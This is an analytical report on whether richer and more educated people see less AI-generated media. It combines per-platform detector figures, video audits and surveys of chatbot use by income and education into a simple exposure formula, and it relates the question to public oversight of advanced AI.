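# Who Sees AI-Generated Media: Income, Education, Age and Public Oversight of Advanced AI

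## The claim that the well-off will escape AI-generated media

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by an AI system. People posted it online well before the current generation of AI, but making it took money or skill. That changed after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion became freely available. In *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, a Columbia University report, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) write that the cost of producing one more article or picture fell almost to zero while the channels for spreading it multiplied.

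Much AI-generated media is called AI slop, meaning cheap synthetic media that people or companies produce in bulk, usually for advertising revenue or attention. A famous early example is "Shrimp Jesus", a set of images combining Christ with shellfish that spread across Facebook in 2024. Spam networks were behind many of the posts, which first collected engagement and later steered users to scam sites or pages full of advertisements. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025.

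Several writers have predicted that people with money and education will see the least AI-generated media, because they will pay to avoid it or know how to, while the majority will keep seeing it. If this split lasted, it would be a case of epistemic stratification, the division of society into groups with unequal access to reliable information.

### The slop economy

Jason Miklian and Kristian Hoelscher (2025) put the prediction most sharply in *The AI slop online is drowning democracy*, an essay for the Los Angeles Times. They began with clips people made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, in its first month (Princess Diana on a parkour course, Kurt Cobain playing pogs), then turned to a larger but more mundane problem. They call it the "slop economy", a second-tier internet for people who do not pay for content. In their account, subscribers can find good information, while everyone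 else gets what advertising will fund on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, which is increasingly material that costs almost nothing to make. They say billions of people already have this kind of internet.

Producers who are paid by the view can earn more by publishing more, and AI lets them do so at almost no cost. Platforms that sell advertising gain from whatever holds people's attention. Neither loses much when the content has little substance. A publisher that lives on subscriptions has more to lose, because readers who find its product worthless can cancel.

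Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide* (2025) describes a divide in the quality of what people get online, whereas the older "digital divide" was mainly about who had a connection. They argue that in the United States, affluent and educated people read paid sites such as The New York Times and The Atlantic while others rely on free clickbait from Meta and TikTok. In much of the developing world, where whole populations came online quickly and without strong media institutions, they argue that the internet could come to consist mostly of slop.

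The prediction does not depend on viewers being deceived, because Miklian and Hoelscher count even true content as slop if it is trivial or lacks context and takes up attention that would otherwise have gone to something of substance. Viewers who spot every fake still lose the time they spend watching. Miklian and Hoelscher also expect the split to reinforce itself. Platforms tune their feeds for engagement, which favors thin content, and audiences get used to it, so a company that tries to raise its standards may find that its users reject the change.

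Miklian and Hoelscher's data, however, come from a survey of Silicon Valley software developers about the ethics and politics of their work. They found, for instance, that 74% would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms if they felt pressure to do so. They did not measure what richer and poorer people see, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish a causal connection between developers' beliefs and a divided audience. The divided audience is therefore a hypothesis, and people had been suggesting similar ideas for some years.

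### Two older complaints

*The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free* (2020), an essay by Nathan J. Robinson in the magazine Current Affairs, complains that the New York Times, the New Yorker and the Financial Times charge their readers while Breitbart, Fox News and InfoWars are free. His clearest example came from early in the pandemic. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, gave away an article by Richard Epstein that played down the coronavirus, while the New Yorker interview that took Epstein's argument apart required a subscription. Robinson objected to the difference in price. He did not think publishers were wrong to charge, since good writing costs money, and he did not think the New York Times reliably gave its subscribers a sound picture of the world. He was writing in 2020, however, when people still had to write the free material.

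The other complaint is that human attention has become something the rich buy. Nellie Bowles, in The New York Times' *Human contact is now a luxury good* (2019), described Bill Langlois, a 68-year-old retired machine operator in low-income housing in Massachusetts, who spent his days talking to Sox, a cartoon cat on a tablet. Wealthy families were meanwhile paying for schools with almost no screens. Bowles argued that the rich could afford to stop selling their data and attention and that the poor and the middle class could not. Workers in the Philippines and Latin America typed Sox's replies. A chatbot does not need those workers, and in December 2024 Jessica Grose's New York Times column *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good* described the usual defence of doing without them, which is that a chatbot is "better than nothing" for people who would otherwise get no help at all.

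Sherry Turkle, who studies technology and society at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Bowles that human contact differs from other luxuries because not everybody wants it. She said people flee to screens as they flee to fast food. Mary Harrington develops the food comparison in an essay that the Oman Observer republished as *Thinking is a luxury good* (2025). She argues that when engineered snacks became plentiful, people with money and support stayed healthy, while obesity became associated with poverty. She expects reading to follow the same pattern, with a small group protecting its ability to concentrate and a much larger population becoming effectively "post-literate". One Silicon Valley school in the Waldorf tradition, which is averse to devices, charges $34,000 a year.

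The comparison does not show whether price or habit keeps people in the free tier. Good free journalism would help them leave it only if the reason is price. Miklian and Hoelscher allow for both explanations. They suggest that public broadcasters such as the BBC could run free, personalised feeds of high-quality material, but they also remark that nobody can legislate people into reading serious news.

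### Four claims in one

The prediction sounds like a single statement. It contains four:

1. Social groups differ in how much synthetic media they see.
2. Exposure is higher lower down, so that people with less money or schooling see more.
3. The gap widens as synthetic media grows.
4. The gap harms people's knowledge.

A person could accept any one of these claims and doubt the next. The way exposure rises or falls with income, education or age is called the exposure gradient, and a steep gradient by age would not necessarily have anything to do with class. The gradient could also run in the opposite direction to the one Miklian and Hoelscher expect. The prediction usually treats income and education as interchangeable, but they offer different defences. Income helps people pay for subscriptions, while education can give them the skill to spot a fabricated photograph, so a badly paid librarian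 may be protected in a different way from a rich man who never reads.

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, returns to a hypothesis that Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien put forward in 1970. They proposed that as information spreads through a society, people of higher status pick it up faster, so the gap in knowledge grows even though everybody may learn something. The claim about synthetic media also predicts a widening gap, but in exposure to slop, with the poor accumulating it faster.

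The claim is also ambiguous, because the gap in exposure can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose synthetic items make up 10% of what poorer people see and 5% of what richer people see, and some years later the figures are 30% and 15%. The difference has grown from 5 percentage points to 15, but the ratio is still two to one, so whether the gap has widened depends on which measure a researcher reports. Both are defensible, since the ratio describes how well the rich avoid synthetic media relative to the poor, while the difference describes how much the two groups' exposure has diverged.

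Even if the rest of the prediction came true, AI-generated media might not harm people's knowledge. Synthetic cat videos could replace human-made ones, for example, without affecting anyone's grasp of public affairs. The harm could also be severe with no difference in exposure between the well-off and everyone else, if people at all income levels saw the same large amount of AI-generated media and knew less as a result.

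The knowledge most at issue here is knowledge about AI itself. Public oversight means citizens learning what AI developers do and being able to make them, or governments, answer for it. It matters most for advanced AI, the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors, because a few companies build these systems and most people will never see inside one. Citizens depend on journalists, researchers and officials to find out what is happening, and they need the time and inclination to read about it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes an industry that needs broad social permission for data centres, workplace automation and AI in schools and government, while investors, technology giants and heavy professional users capture the clearest gains. Under epistemic stratification, the people best placed to question the companies would disproportionately be those benefiting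 from them, while the majority would have the least information on which to give or refuse permission. These systems would also produce much of the material that crowded out reporting about them.

### Ambient and chosen exposure

People encounter synthetic media in two ways. Ambient exposure is what reaches them unasked, such as a Facebook picture of a flood that never happened, a machine-written summary above search results, or a playlist containing songs no musician recorded. Chosen exposure is AI output they ask for, mainly from chatbots, as when a tenant pastes in a lease and asks what a clause means.

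Some cases are harder to classify. The woman with the recipe did ask a question, but she asked a search engine, and the company chose to show her a summary, so it counts as ambient. Someone who deliberately follows an account that posts AI videos has chosen them, even though they arrive in a feed.

Whether the well-off escape AI-generated media depends on whether the count includes material they ask for. For example, a lawyer might subscribe to two newspapers, never open TikTok, and read thirty pages of chatbot output in a working day, while her neighbour uses no chatbot but watches an hour of short videos every evening, some of them synthetic. If only unrequested material counts, she has escaped and he has not. But she may well read more AI-generated material in a morning than he sees in a week once her chatbot output is included. Both counts are correct, and a survey that asks people how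 often they "come across AI content" will mix them up.

### How much, and how good

The quantity of synthetic media a person sees can be measured as an amount or as a share of everything they see. Saturation is a state in which that share is large. Someone who spends four hours a day in feeds that are 10% synthetic sees 24 minutes of synthetic media, twice as much as someone who spends half an hour a day in feeds that are 40% synthetic, even though the second person's feeds are four times as saturated.

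None of this shows whether the material is any good. Slop is only a subset of AI-generated content, and Weedon and colleagues found no consensus on where it begins. Participants at the expert meeting behind their report disagreed over whether the word should imply a judgment at all, since some of what critics call slop is satire or play, and earlier critics dismissed tabloids and reality television before others found value in them. Two people might each see fifty synthetic items in a day, but one might see competent translations checked by an editor and the other invented celebrity deaths.

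Measuring quality is possible but slow. Weedon and colleagues describe work by Chantal Shaib and others at Northeastern University, who had professional editors annotate news articles and answers to questions. Whether a text was slop remained subjective, but the editors' judgments consistently reflected how useful, accurate, fairly framed and well written it was. Relevance and style mattered most in news, while accuracy and structure mattered most in answers to questions. Existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce these judgments. Software that estimates how much of a website AI wrote therefore does not measure the website's quality.

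### Four ways it could turn out

The affluent may opt out of AI-generated media, as Miklian and Hoelscher expect. Opting out includes any way of reducing exposure, whether by paying, leaving, filtering or abstaining. If this expectation is right, people with money and education should spend less of their time in free feeds and more of it with human-made work, and should see less AI-generated media overall. Paying for media would reduce their exposure only if it bought human-made work, so subscribing to a newspaper filled with machine-written copy would not help.

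Axios describes nearly the opposite, with the affluent seeing the most AI because they ask for it. It contrasts people who use the newest models for coding and research with people who meet AI passively, through search summaries, customer-service bots and app features they may not recognise as AI. On this view, heavy use of AI is a sign of advantage, and the deprived get too little of the good kind. Both accounts can be true, because the same person can have more chosen exposure than others but less ambient exposure, as the lawyer and her neighbour show.

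Everyone might instead see roughly the same amount of AI-generated media, but of different quality. Axios lists free users, paying users, power users, preview users and insiders, each with better tools than the group before. Morisco attributes the difference to readers. He assumes that access to AI will be widespread, that educated people will more often question what a chatbot tells them and compare it with other sources, and that less educated people will more often accept it. If so, two people could read the same paragraph and only one would be misinformed. He offers this as theory and presents no data.

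Another possibility is that the typical person, rich or poor, sees little AI-generated media, and a small minority of heavy users sees most of it. This pattern is easy to miss in averages. Imagine fifty poorer people and fifty richer people. Ten of the hundred see ninety AI-generated items a day, and the other ninety see one. If six of the heavy users are poorer and four are richer, the poorer half averages about 11.7 items a day and the richer half about 8.1. A newspaper could truthfully report that poorer people see 44% more AI-generated media. Yet the typical person in each half sees one item a day, and the heavy users' exposure has less to do with income than with how they use their phones.

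## How much AI-generated media each platform carries and who sees it

To tell these patterns apart, a researcher needs to know where people spend their viewing time and how much of what they find there is synthetic. A simple formula combines the two:

E = Σ w·s·(1 − f)

E, the synthetic share of everything a person sees, is the sum of w × s × (1 − f) over the platforms that person uses. For each platform, w is its share of the person's viewing, s is the synthetic share of its feed, and f is the fraction of the synthetic material that a filter removes. If someone spends half their viewing time on a platform whose feed is 20% synthetic, and a filter removes a quarter of that synthetic material, the platform adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points, to E. Multiplying E by the person's total hours of viewing gives the hours of synthetic media they see.

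The formula assumes that human-made items replace the ones a filter removes. If 40 of the 100 items in a feed are synthetic and a filter removes half of those 40, the synthetic share falls to 20%. Without replacement, 20 of the remaining 80 items would be synthetic, or 25%. For a person who filters nothing, f is zero and E is a weighted average of the platforms' synthetic shares.

Income or education could change any of the three terms. Richer people might use different platforms, see different things on the same platform, or filter more. Miklian and Hoelscher's prediction is mostly about w, since they expect affluent people to spend less of their time in free feeds.

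### What two detector companies found

Most of the evidence on how much AI-generated media each platform carries comes from companies that sell AI detectors, software that estimates whether an AI system made an item. One of them, GPTZero, offers a Chrome extension that labels posts as users scroll. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Mangla and Cui (2026) analysed 43 million distinct posts that these users scanned between February 23 and October 31, 2026. From July to October, the tool flagged 18% of posts on five social platforms as AI-written and another 3% as a mixture of human and AI writing. LinkedIn had the highest share at 42%, followed by Facebook at 25%, X at 13%, and Reddit and YouTube at about 5%.

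In July 2026, Pangram, a competitor of GPTZero, published a smaller analysis, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026). It used 1,002,627 posts from people who had installed Pangram's extension since late April and agreed to share their results. The tool scanned only items longer than 50 words and flagged 13.8% of them. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the scanned items and 62% of the flagged ones. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives Pangram's rates by length, which appear here beside GPTZero's.

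| Platform | GPTZero, all posts, July–October 2026 | Pangram, 50–250 words, April–June 2026 | Pangram, over 250 words, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | no figure | 28% | 31% |
| Facebook | 25% | no figure | no figure |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | no figure | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube | about 5% | no figure | no figure |

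The two companies use different detectors, have different users and cover different months, so we shouldn't expect their exact percentages to match. But both rank LinkedIn highest, X well below it and Reddit lower still. That agreement is better evidence than either company's percentages alone.

Long posts are more likely to be AI-written on almost every platform. GPTZero flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters. Pangram flagged about one in four items over 250 words, and found the exception on Substack, where longer posts were slightly less likely to be AI-written than shorter ones. X's long articles had the highest share of AI-generated and mixed writing combined, with Pangram classing 23.9% as AI-generated and 22.9% as mixed.

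Reddit's overall figure is low because of its replies, which made up 72% of the Reddit items that Pangram scanned. People wrote 98.1% of those replies. Among the posts that start a discussion, the AI share was 11.6%, slightly above X's 10.0%. People who read the replies therefore see a much smaller share of AI writing than people who read only the posts.

Spero's explanation for LinkedIn is that people are very willing to let AI speak for them under their real names in professional settings, and less willing in casual or anonymous ones. LinkedIn also has a button that offers AI help with posts. A LinkedIn executive announced that the company would detect and demote AI-generated posts, and Spero reports that the announcement was itself AI-generated.

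The trend over time is less clear than the ranking. GPTZero's average rose from about 10% in February to 19% in July, and has since stayed between 18% and 19%. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, links this levelling off to measures that the platforms took against AI posts. But the February average covered LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the July average added Facebook and YouTube. Part of the near-doubling could come from that change, or from users scrolling more on one site and less on another. Figures for a single platform avoid most of this problem. LinkedIn's share rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

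### How a browser extension produces these numbers

A detector is a classifier trained on writing by people and by language models to score a new text by which kind it resembles. It flags every text that scores above a cut-off its makers choose. When a user opens LinkedIn, the extension runs the text of each post that loads through the classifier and shows a label beside the post. The company then calculates the share of scanned posts that were flagged.

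The classifier makes two kinds of error, flagging text that a person wrote (a false positive) and missing text that AI wrote (a false negative). If d is the share of AI posts that it catches and e is the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is

p = s·d + (1 − s)·e, and so s = (p − e) ÷ (d − e).

If a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, LinkedIn's 42% implies a true share of about 46%, and Reddit's 5% implies about 4.5%. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human posts instead, LinkedIn's true share would still be about 44%, but Reddit's would fall to 1.2%. False flags could therefore account for most of the posts flagged on Reddit.

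Outsiders have trouble checking d and e. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit of Pangram, GPTZero and two other detectors, attributes this to the companies' reliance on proprietary data and methods. Anyone can still test a detector on social media posts from before 2019, when capable language models were not yet public. Almost everything it flags among those posts is a mistake. Both companies also have a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI writing, since that gives people a reason to buy a detector. This is a reason for caution about the absolute numbers, though it does not obviously explain why two rivals would both put LinkedIn first.

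The extensions' users are not typical either. People who install a tool to spot AI writing probably dislike it, and may have installed the tool because their feeds were already full of it, which would push the figures up. But platforms adjust feeds to behaviour. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that he does not open posts the tool flags. If LinkedIn responds by showing people like him fewer such posts, the figures are too low for everyone else. It is unclear from the published data which effect is larger. The extensions also run in desktop browsers, so they miss what people see in phone apps.

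Both companies also count each post once, however many people saw it. If AI wrote 18 of 100 posts and those posts got half as many views as the others on average, they would make up about 10% of views. If they got twice as many, they would make up about 31%. The formula requires AI's share of views, but 18% is its share of distinct posts.

### Two viewers

With GPTZero's figures and no filtering, the formula gives an answer for any mix of platforms it covers. Someone who divides their viewing 60/40 between LinkedIn and Reddit has

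E = 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 5% = 27.2%.

Someone who divides it 70/30 between Facebook and YouTube has

E = 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5% = 19.0%.

The LinkedIn reader, who seems to be the better-off of the two, sees proportionally more AI writing. At Pangram's rates, this person's exposure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 19%, if they read only short posts on LinkedIn, and about 30% if they read only long ones.

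The YouTube figure is the weakest part of the estimate for the second viewer. GPTZero says its tool scans the text on a feed, but people mostly go to YouTube to watch videos. The 5% figure therefore applies to the text around the videos, not the share of videos made by AI.

### Video feeds

Text detectors don't cover video, which accounts for a great deal of viewing. YouTube (2026) reports that Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, averages 200 billion views a day. To estimate how much of such a feed is AI-generated, researchers usually open a new account, watch what the platform serves and classify each video by hand.

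Kapwing, which makes online video-editing software, measured how much AI-generated video new accounts are shown on YouTube and TikTok. Its researchers recorded the first 500 Shorts that YouTube served to a new account and found that 104 of them, or 21%, were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts the share for a new TikTok account at 59%, and classifies 57.4% of the TikTok videos aimed at children as slop. The 59% figure comes from one account and 500 videos, which people classified by eye, according to Southern (2026), *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*.

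The ordinary sampling error on 500 videos is only about four percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger because all 500 came from one account. A new account is also unusual, because the platform has no viewing history for it and serves whatever tends to hold new viewers' attention. Most people's feeds reflect months or years of their own choices, and those choices matter a lot. In Kapwing's count by category, only 1.3% of TikTok fashion videos were slop. Search Engine Journal describes a different sort of count, in which researchers screened more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok and could identify 57, about 5%, as AI-generated. People who look for something specific may see far less synthetic video than the new-account tests suggest.

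This is also why audits of feeds are scarce. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland, examined search results instead, because people who engage with synthetic content are shown more of it than people who avoid it, so no single feed represents the platform. A search for a given topic is easier to repeat and compare across countries. For the same reason, s varies from person to person. Two people can each spend an hour a day on TikTok, one seeing mostly clips of real cooks and the other mostly AI-animated fruit. A comparable count of synthetic video on Facebook, where the Shrimp Jesus images spread, is harder to find.

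Replacing YouTube's 5% with Kapwing's 21% raises the second viewer's exposure from 19% to about 24%, which nearly closes the gap with the LinkedIn reader. This mixes two kinds of measurement, since Kapwing counted videos on a new account and GPTZero counted text that existing users saw. Kapwing's figure is still closer to what someone on YouTube sees.

### Who uses which platform

Estimating exposure by income group requires knowing which platforms each group uses. The polling company Verasight surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,519 American adults in early September 2025 for its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), which breaks down platform use by income and education. The table gives the share of each group who ever use each platform.

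| Platform | Income under $50,000 | Income over $150,000 | High school or less | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 73% | 62% | 74% | 66% |
| TikTok | 39% | 21% | 44% | 22% |
| LinkedIn | 32% | 62% | 30% | 62% |
| X | 36% | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Reddit | 41% | 49% | 39% | 49% |
| YouTube | 91% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

LinkedIn and TikTok have the steepest gradients, and they run in opposite directions. High earners are about twice as likely as low earners to use LinkedIn and about half as likely to use TikTok. Facebook leans towards people with less money, but only moderately, and nearly everyone uses YouTube. With 1,519 people spread over four income bands, differences of four or five points mean little. (Verasight also prints identical figures for X by education and by political party, so one of those rows is probably a mistake.)

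The platform with the most AI-written text is therefore the one that affluent and educated people favour most strongly, while the feed with the highest measured share of synthetic video has a poorer and less educated audience. These patterns have opposite effects on how exposure varies with income and education, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the net effect.

Suppose that everybody spends the same amount of time on each platform they use. The share of a group using a platform then serves as that platform's weight. For people earning under $50,000, with GPTZero's rates on its five platforms, exposure is

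(73×25 + 32×42 + 36×13 + 41×5 + 91×5) ÷ (73 + 32 + 36 + 41 + 91) ≈ 15.7%.

For people earning over $150,000 it is 17.6%, so the richer group sees slightly more. But equal time is a poor assumption for LinkedIn, which many people open only occasionally. The next table shows the results if LinkedIn users spend a tenth as long there as on each other platform, and if video is included (TikTok at 59% and YouTube at 21%).

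| Assumption | Under $50,000 | Over $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time, text only | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Little time on LinkedIn, text only | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Equal time, video included | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| Little time on LinkedIn, video included | 24.2% | 21.3% |

Whether poorer or richer people see more AI-generated media depends on the assumptions. The last row is probably the most realistic, and it fits the prediction that poorer people see more, but by only three percentage points. If TikTok users also spend three times as long there as on each other platform, the gap grows to about five points, with the poorer group at 32% and the richer at 26%. The difference between a person who reads only LinkedIn and one who reads only Reddit is 37 points in GPTZero's data, so on these numbers the platforms a person uses matter much more than their income group.

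The calculation leaves out two things that could produce a larger gap. First, it gives every user of a platform the same s, but feeds adapt to the person, and the rates may differ by income in ways nobody has measured. Second, it covers only shares, so it misses any difference in the hours that richer and poorer people spend in feeds. Verasight's survey cannot show whether those hours differ, because it asked whether people ever use each platform, not for how long. Its respondents also answered about a year before GPTZero's July–October scans, and people may have moved between platforms since.

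If there is a class divide, it is also in the kind of material people see, since E counts both a LinkedIn post that a consultant drafted with a chatbot and a TikTok clip of a talking animal.

### Uploads and listening

A platform can receive a lot of AI-generated media without its users encountering much of it. The music streaming service Deezer has run its own AI detector on uploads since the beginning of 2025. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

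Even that share overstates how much people listen to AI-generated music. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks make up roughly 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

Deezer is receiving more AI-generated music, but the share of streams going to it has stayed about the same. *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026) reported in April that the company was receiving about 75,000 such tracks a day and that they already accounted for 1–3% of streams. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026) attributes the low share to the company's policy of keeping detected tracks out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, which excluded more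 than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026.

The policy probably matters, but Deezer has no comparison group, and there is another explanation for the low share of streams. Each day's uploads are all new, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of music that listeners already know. Most new tracks by unknown musicians also get very few plays, so a large number of unfamiliar songs would be expected to get a low share of streams even without the policy, whether or not AI made them. Deezer also has a reason to credit detection, because it licenses its detector to other companies.

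For social class, it matters more who does the filtering. Deezer removes AI tracks from recommendations for all its listeners, so this protection does not depend on a listener's income or skill. If a platform leaves filtering to individual users, exposure to the same uploads may vary with class very differently.

The distinction between supply and exposure applies to text as well. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to measure AI writing online, in which researchers collected about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit and trained detectors to classify them. That collection shows what people post, while the browser extensions come closer to measuring exposure because they record a post only if it appeared on somebody's screen.

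### Asking people and following them

Verasight asked 1,000 American adults in May 2026 how often they see AI on social media (*Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes*, 2026). About 20% said always, 36% said often, 25% said sometimes, and 16% said never or almost never.

Answers like these depend on how well people recognize AI-generated media as well as how much of it they see. A graphic designer who notices signs of AI generation may answer "always", while her father, whose feed contains more synthetic pictures than hers, answers "almost never" because he takes them for photographs. If educated people are better at spotting AI, they will report seeing more of it than others who see the same amount, and a survey could show a difference in exposure that does not exist. Verasight's published result is national, with no breakdown by income or education.

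A representative panel of people who let researchers record each item that appears on their screens, and who report their income and schooling, would settle the question of who sees AI-generated media. No research group appears to have published data from such a panel. When Pangram released its figures, its chief executive, Max Spero, said in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that how much AI content people see had not really been studied before. The reporter, who regularly covers AI slop, had not seen other data that tried to measure its popularity.

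Pangram's data is the closest thing to a panel, but its users shared their results anonymously, so researchers cannot match them to income or education. Researchers also cannot tell from the published averages whether a small minority of heavy users sees most of the synthetic posts. To measure this, a panel would have to cover phones as well as desktop browsers, and video as well as text, because much of the difference in viewing between income groups is on TikTok.

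## Digital divides and who chooses to use AI

Chosen exposure is easier to measure than ambient exposure because people generally know when they have used a chatbot and can tell pollsters. Several pollsters have broken down the answers by income and education, and they agree that richer and better-educated people use chatbots more. It is less clear whether that gap will last. Researchers have debated the same question about earlier media since 1970, and their findings give little reason to assume that such gaps always widen.

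### The knowledge gap

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, who proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, gave several reasons why people of higher status would learn faster from the news. They tend to read better, already have more background knowledge to connect new facts to, and have more friends who talk about public affairs. Newspapers also wrote mainly for them.

The hypothesis predicts that the gap in knowledge between more and less educated people will grow while a topic is in the news. Between 1949 and 1965, for example, American pollsters repeatedly asked whether people would ever reach the moon. The share who said yes rose at every level of education, but fastest among people who had been to college. The hypothesis also predicts that, at any one moment, education will matter more for topics that get heavy coverage than for topics that get little.

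Yoori Hwang and Se-Hoon Jeong pooled thirty-five years of such studies in a 2009 meta-analysis, *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis*. They found a moderate average correlation between education and knowledge, about 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they did not find the growth over time that had made the hypothesis interesting, and the gap was no larger for heavily publicised topics. Critics also complain, as Morisco notes, that researchers never defined clearly enough what counts as knowledge.

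The older research mostly found a stable gap, so the claim that the gap in exposure to synthetic media will widen needs separate evidence.

### Three levels of the digital divide

Research on the digital divide began with access, meaning who had a computer and a connection, which researchers call the first-level divide. The second-level divide is in skill and use, and the third-level divide is in what people gain or lose as a result. For example, suppose two neighbours have the same phone and the same free chatbot. Anna uses it to work out that her electricity company has overcharged her, and Ben uses it to write limericks. They have equal access but differ in use, and if Anna gets her money back, they also differ in outcome.

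Chatbots complicate the first level of the digital divide, since anyone with an internet connection can use one for free. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, therefore treat adoption as partly a matter of willingness. They surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 373 did not use chatbots. About 40% of these non-users had not heard of chatbots or did not know how to use them. The other 60% preferred to go without or saw no use for them. A free course might help people who lack the skill but would do little for those who are not interested.

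### Chatbot use by income and education

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49% ever used a chatbot. The figure was 41% for lower-income adults, 49% for middle-income adults and 66% for upper-income adults. Pew adjusts income for household size and local prices, so that a family of three counts as lower-income below about $51,900 and upper-income above about $155,600. (Use also falls steeply with age.)

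Census Bureau data from June 2025 show a steeper gradient. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 used AI, compared with 77% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. By education, household use ranges from 30% for people who did not finish high school to 75% for people with a bachelor's degree. Part of the steepness probably comes from the survey question, which asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. Richer households tend to be larger, so they include more people who might have used it. The lowest income band also covers much lower incomes than Pew's.

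The digital divide is wider for regular AI use than for occasional use. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 20% of college-educated adults used AI daily, compared with 8% of adults without a college education. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used it.

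Parikh and colleagues point out that people who never open a chatbot may still encounter AI, for instance when an insurer's software handles their claim. Consistent with this, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results, while 49% used chatbots. Surveys of chatbot use therefore leave out much of the AI output that non-users see.

### Which chatbots

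The income gap in chatbot use varies greatly by service. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 and recorded the household income of each service's weekly users. Half of American adults live in households earning $100,000 or more, so if a share h of a service's users come from those households, people in them are h ÷ (1 − h) times as likely to use it as everyone else. For ChatGPT, h is 60.3%, so the ratio is 0.603 ÷ 0.397, or about 1.5.

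| Service | Share of weekly users in households earning $100,000 or more | Share in households earning under $50,000 | Relative rate of use, $100,000 or more against less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 15% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Grok | 56% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32% | 0.6 |
| All US adults | 50% | 24% | |

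Only 201 respondents used Claude, so its ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 5.4. Even the low end is twice ChatGPT's ratio. Meta AI is the exception, with the poorest users of any of the services, poorer than the population as a whole. Meta builds it into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so people are more likely to come across it while doing something else than they are with the other services. Some of its use is closer to passive exposure than to a deliberate choice. Facebook's audience also leans towards people with less money.

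### Whether the gap is growing

A widening gap can mean a growing difference or a growing ratio, and for chatbot use, often only one of the two is growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives use by education in April and November 2025. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) tracked visits to ChatGPT on the home computers of a large panel of American households, so its data don't depend on people's memories. The table compares the least and most educated groups for NORC, and low- and high-income households for the browsing data.

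| Measure | Date | Lower group | Higher group | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use of AI, by education (NORC) | April 2025 | 39% | 59% | 20 | 1.51 |
| | November 2025 | 50% | 78% | 28 | 1.56 |
| Use of AI at work, by education (NORC) | April 2025 | 27% | 58% | 31 | 2.15 |
| | November 2025 | 38% | 74% | 36 | 1.95 |
| Ever used ChatGPT on a home computer, by income (Blank and colleagues) | Late 2023 | 7.1% | 12.0% | 4.9 | 1.69 |
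| | Late 2024 | 13.3% | 20.3% | 7.0 | 1.53 |

The difference grew on all three measures, but the ratio fell on two of them and barely moved on the third. Blank and colleagues describe a widening "generative AI divide", which is correct for the difference. In relative terms, however, low-income households were catching up, since their use grew by 87% in a year, compared with 69% for high-income households. NORC interviewed only about 1,100 people in each round, so chance alone could produce an eight-point change in the gap.

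The browsing data exclude phones, which probably matters more for poorer households, so they may exaggerate the gap. The lowest income bands had higher use than the bands just above them, probably because they include many students and recent graduates.

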